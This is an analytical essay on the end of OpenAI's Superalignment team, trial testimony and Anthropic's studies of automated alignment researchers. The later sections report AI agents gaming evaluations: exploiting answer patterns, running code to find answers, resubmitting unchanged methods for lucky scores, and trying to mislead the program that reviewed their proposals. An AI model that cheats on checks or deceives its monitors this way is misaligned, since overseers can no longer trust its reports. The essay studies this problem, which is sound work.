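Kahn's sources stayed anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their shares. OpenAI required departing employees to sign an agreement not to criticise the company or reveal that this clause existed. Anyone who refused would lose their vested equity (shares they had already earned), and anyone who signed and then spoke out could lose it too. After the news site Vox reported these terms, Altman said he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. He also said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's equity and was changing the paperwork.

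Because of the agreements, former staff's silence before May 2024 is almost no evidence that they were content. The agreements also make Leike's criticism somewhat more credible, because he had reason to think it could cost him money. But he wasn't neutral, since he had just lost an argument about resources, and people who lose such arguments tend to think the winners had bad priorities.

Some of the people involved testified under oath two years later, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial in spring 2026. Musk, another co-founder, had sued the company for allegedly betraying its non-profit mission. Rosie Campbell, a former employee called by Musk's lawyers, told the court that OpenAI had become less focused on research and more on commercial products during her years there, as The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported. Her account fits Leike's complaint, although she worked on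 a different team, AGI Readiness. OpenAI's lawyers got her to agree that in her "speculative opinion" its approach to safety was better than that of Musk's AI company, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*.

According to The Mendocino Voice's account of her sworn testimony, Campbell learned at the end of 2024 that OpenAI would dissolve both her own team and Superalignment. OpenAI had already dissolved Superalignment that May, so either Campbell or the reporter probably conflated two events.

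According to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever stands by his role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI ouster* (2026), Sutskever told the court that Superalignment had been doing OpenAI's most important work "for the long term". He had led the team, so one would expect him to say this. In an October 2025 deposition, reported in CTech's *Ilya Sutskever breaks silence on OpenAI departure*, he said he left because he had "a big new vision", which became the company Safe Superintelligence. A more attractive project was thus at least part of the reason. But when he left, he had been away from OpenAI's work for months, so it is unclear whether he would have wanted a new project if he had kept his influence at OpenAI.

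Several other witnesses, including OpenAI's chief futurist, disputed that the company had abandoned its safety commitments to pursue profit (Miller, 2026, *OpenAI trial concludes with testimony about Musk's outburst during company-wide meeting*). The jury rejected Musk's case (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but the verdict does not settle why Superalignment ended. The judge had warned the lawyers that "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence" (AP, 2026, *Worries about AI’s risks to humanity loom over the trial*).

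### Why the team ended

OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team within days of its leaders' departures. The departures explain the timing, but they were not the whole cause, because OpenAI could have appointed new leaders and kept the other 25 people together. OpenAI's debate research had also faded after the people who led it moved on, but that project was much smaller, and OpenAI had never publicly promised it a fifth of the company's computing power. Dispersing a team of this size so quickly suggests that the company's leaders no longer wanted this work as a separate priority.

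The shortage of computing power also contributed to Leike's departure. If OpenAI had met the team's requests, he would have had less reason to leave, and the team might well have survived without Sutskever. The team most likely ended because OpenAI preferred to use its computing power elsewhere, the team lost the person best able to contest this, and Leike then gave up on the company.

Better results would probably not have changed the decision. OpenAI publicised the encouraging December paper, but most of the sources say the team found it harder to get computing power afterwards. The decision also doesn't look like self-correction, because there is no sign that anyone at OpenAI had evidence against the research direction or thought they did. There could have been unpublished failures, but then it is odd that Altman and Brockman didn't mention them when Leike criticised the company in public,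 since such failures would have been a good answer.

### The agenda at Anthropic

Leike moved to Anthropic and kept working on the same problem. In April 2026 he and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, a main author of the 2023 paper, were co-authors on a study by Wen, Qiu and colleagues in which AI agents did weak-to-strong research themselves. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 a small teacher model, a student with about eight times as many parameters, and a set of conversations in which the student had to predict which answer people preferred. This task is much like the reward modelling task on which OpenAI's students had done worst.

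Two of the researchers first spent seven days adjusting four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents then reached 0.97 in five days, working a combined 800 hours and costing about $18,000. They proposed ideas, ran experiments, and shared findings and code on a forum. One of their simple ideas, which scored 0.68, was to train the student first on the half of the examples the teacher was most confident about, then on all of them at a lower learning rate.

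The agents could submit as many attempts for scoring as they liked, so the best score may partly reflect luck or quirks of the data. Wen and colleagues therefore tried two of the methods on other subjects. Anthropic's less technical account, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), reports that the best method scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, still twice the human result. The other method scored 0.75 on maths but made the student worse at coding.

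When the researchers tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using the systems Anthropic trains its products with, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues say it was one that scored 0.78, well below the best. They suspected that their way of drawing out what Sonnet 4 knew was too crude, and they had tried only one idea. The result is still a warning that success on small models may not carry over to large ones.

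Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) went further that August in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open models, including deception, flattering agreement with the user, and compliance with jailbreaks. Five agents worked in parallel on each kind for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier research, write a short paper describing a training method, wait for a monitor to approve the code, and train the model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program then tested the result on three to five public benchmarks.

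Chen and colleagues took several precautions against false success. They scored each method by a geometric mean, so a method that failed on any one benchmark scored zero. They rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general ability. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model, and the researchers hid one further benchmark from them. On that benchmark, the agents' leading method beat the untrained model for all ten kinds of misbehaviour. Selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

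The researchers also paid 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the ten problems, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The contest favoured the agents because the people had one attempt and never saw how their ideas performed, while the agents' best method was the best of about 150. The comparison shows that many low-effort attempts can beat a few careful ones, at least where a computer can score the result.

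An experiment near the end of the paper comes closest to the 2023 plan. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours it tested more than 50 sets of training data. With the best set, the model scored 65% on an automated audit of its behaviour, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. A weaker model had done useful alignment work on a stronger one, as OpenAI had hoped. But the two models were almost equally capable, scoring 156 and 158 on an index of general ability, and Sonnet 5 had been trying to raise the score on the same audit used to judge the final result.

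### Whether this vindicates the idea

OpenAI's deadline would have been July 2027. By August 2026, agents could already do part of an alignment researcher's job, which makes the goal look much less fanciful than it may have in 2024. The results support the idea even though some of the same people produced them, because Chen and colleagues used public benchmarks and released their code.

They are weaker evidence of what OpenAI lost by disbanding the team. The agents worked mainly because language models had become much better at research and programming in general, which AI companies were pursuing for commercial reasons anyway. With another year of generous computing power, the Superalignment team might have developed better ways to supervise such agents, but it was very unlikely to have had the agents themselves in 2024. A manager who expected general progress to make this research cheaper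 later could reasonably have delayed it, though nobody at OpenAI is known to have given that reason.

The hardest part of the plan was making the automated researcher trustworthy, and the evidence on this is less encouraging. In the April study, one agent found that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually right, and had the student choose it, ignoring the teacher. Another agent was supposed to predict whether pieces of code were correct, but ran them to find out. The researchers found and disqualified such entries. Limiting the number of submissions stopped the cheating only when the limit was about ten across hundreds of hours of work.

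In the August study, Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of them, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a better score by chance. In eight, it tried to mislead the program that reviewed its proposals. None of these attempts produced a method that the researchers reported. The 2.4% includes only the cheating they caught, and they noted that the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

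Honest agents could fail as well. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) worried mainly about research that looks convincing but contains serious errors that neither people nor agents notice. An example would be a lie detector that misses strategic deception, a problem DeepMind's interpretability team had warned about, if nobody thought to test for it. The paper sets aside sabotage, as well as the possibility that the agents find no solution, in which case people would at least know that they had failed. Geoffrey Irving, the inventor of debate, is one of its four authors.

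This objection hardly applies to what the agents have done so far, because both studies used problems with a clear score. Anthropic said it deliberately chose a problem unusually well suited to automation, and Chen and colleagues warned that their findings might not extend to research that is hard to supervise. Anthropic responds that better weak-to-strong methods could eventually be used to train agents to judge vaguer work. This repeats the 2023 plan, which nobody has yet shown to work.

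The simplest evidence about why OpenAI dropped the agenda is that Leike, one of its two leaders, continued it at another company. He knew its unpublished results, so whatever he had seen at OpenAI had not persuaded him to give it up.

### Three later teams

OpenAI has since reorganised several other groups whose names or duties involved safety or alignment. People often list these changes together. In 2026, for example, *TNW* described Preparedness as the third safety structure that OpenAI had taken apart, after Superalignment and AGI Readiness. Such a list may be fair evidence of how OpenAI treats safety, but it is misleading as a list of abandoned research agendas because the teams did quite different things.

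OpenAI dissolved its AGI Readiness team in late 2024. The team studied the risks of artificial general intelligence and how to reduce them, and one of its main worries was that a few companies might come to control too much of the world's AI. Most of this work is not research on making a model do what people intend. Members could look for other jobs at OpenAI, but Campbell testified that she saw none that would let her focus on the work she wanted to do, so she left. Her case shows why an offer to reassign staff, which Superalignment's members also received, is poor evidence that their work will continue.

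According to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, OpenAI created the Mission Alignment team in 2024 to promote the company's stated mission, that artificial general intelligence should benefit all of humanity. When the team was disbanded in early 2026, its seven employees moved to other teams and its leader, Joshua Achiam, became chief futurist. The team's name was especially easy to misread, and some reports described it as an alignment research team. If Platformer is right, "alignment" here mostly meant keeping the company true to its mission, and the team's end is not evidence about whether any technical approach is promising.

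The Financial Times and OpenAI disagree about whether OpenAI disbanded Preparedness, the team that assessed whether its models could cause catastrophes. The newspaper reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July 2026. On 18 August, an OpenAI spokesperson told TNW, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team" (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026). The Financial Times did not withdraw its report. Both agree that senior staff in existing teams now handle separate risks, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. OpenAI added that these staff all report to its head of safety. The former leader of Preparedness now studies AI that improves itself.

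The dispute is therefore partly about what counts as a team. Spreading the work out could weaken it, since nobody below the head of safety may be responsible for all of it. It could also help, as TNW pointed out, by putting the people who assess a risk next to those who build the models. At least some of the work continued after the team reportedly ended. In early August, OpenAI slowed down its next model because it found that the model's hacking abilities had reached a level the company considered critical.
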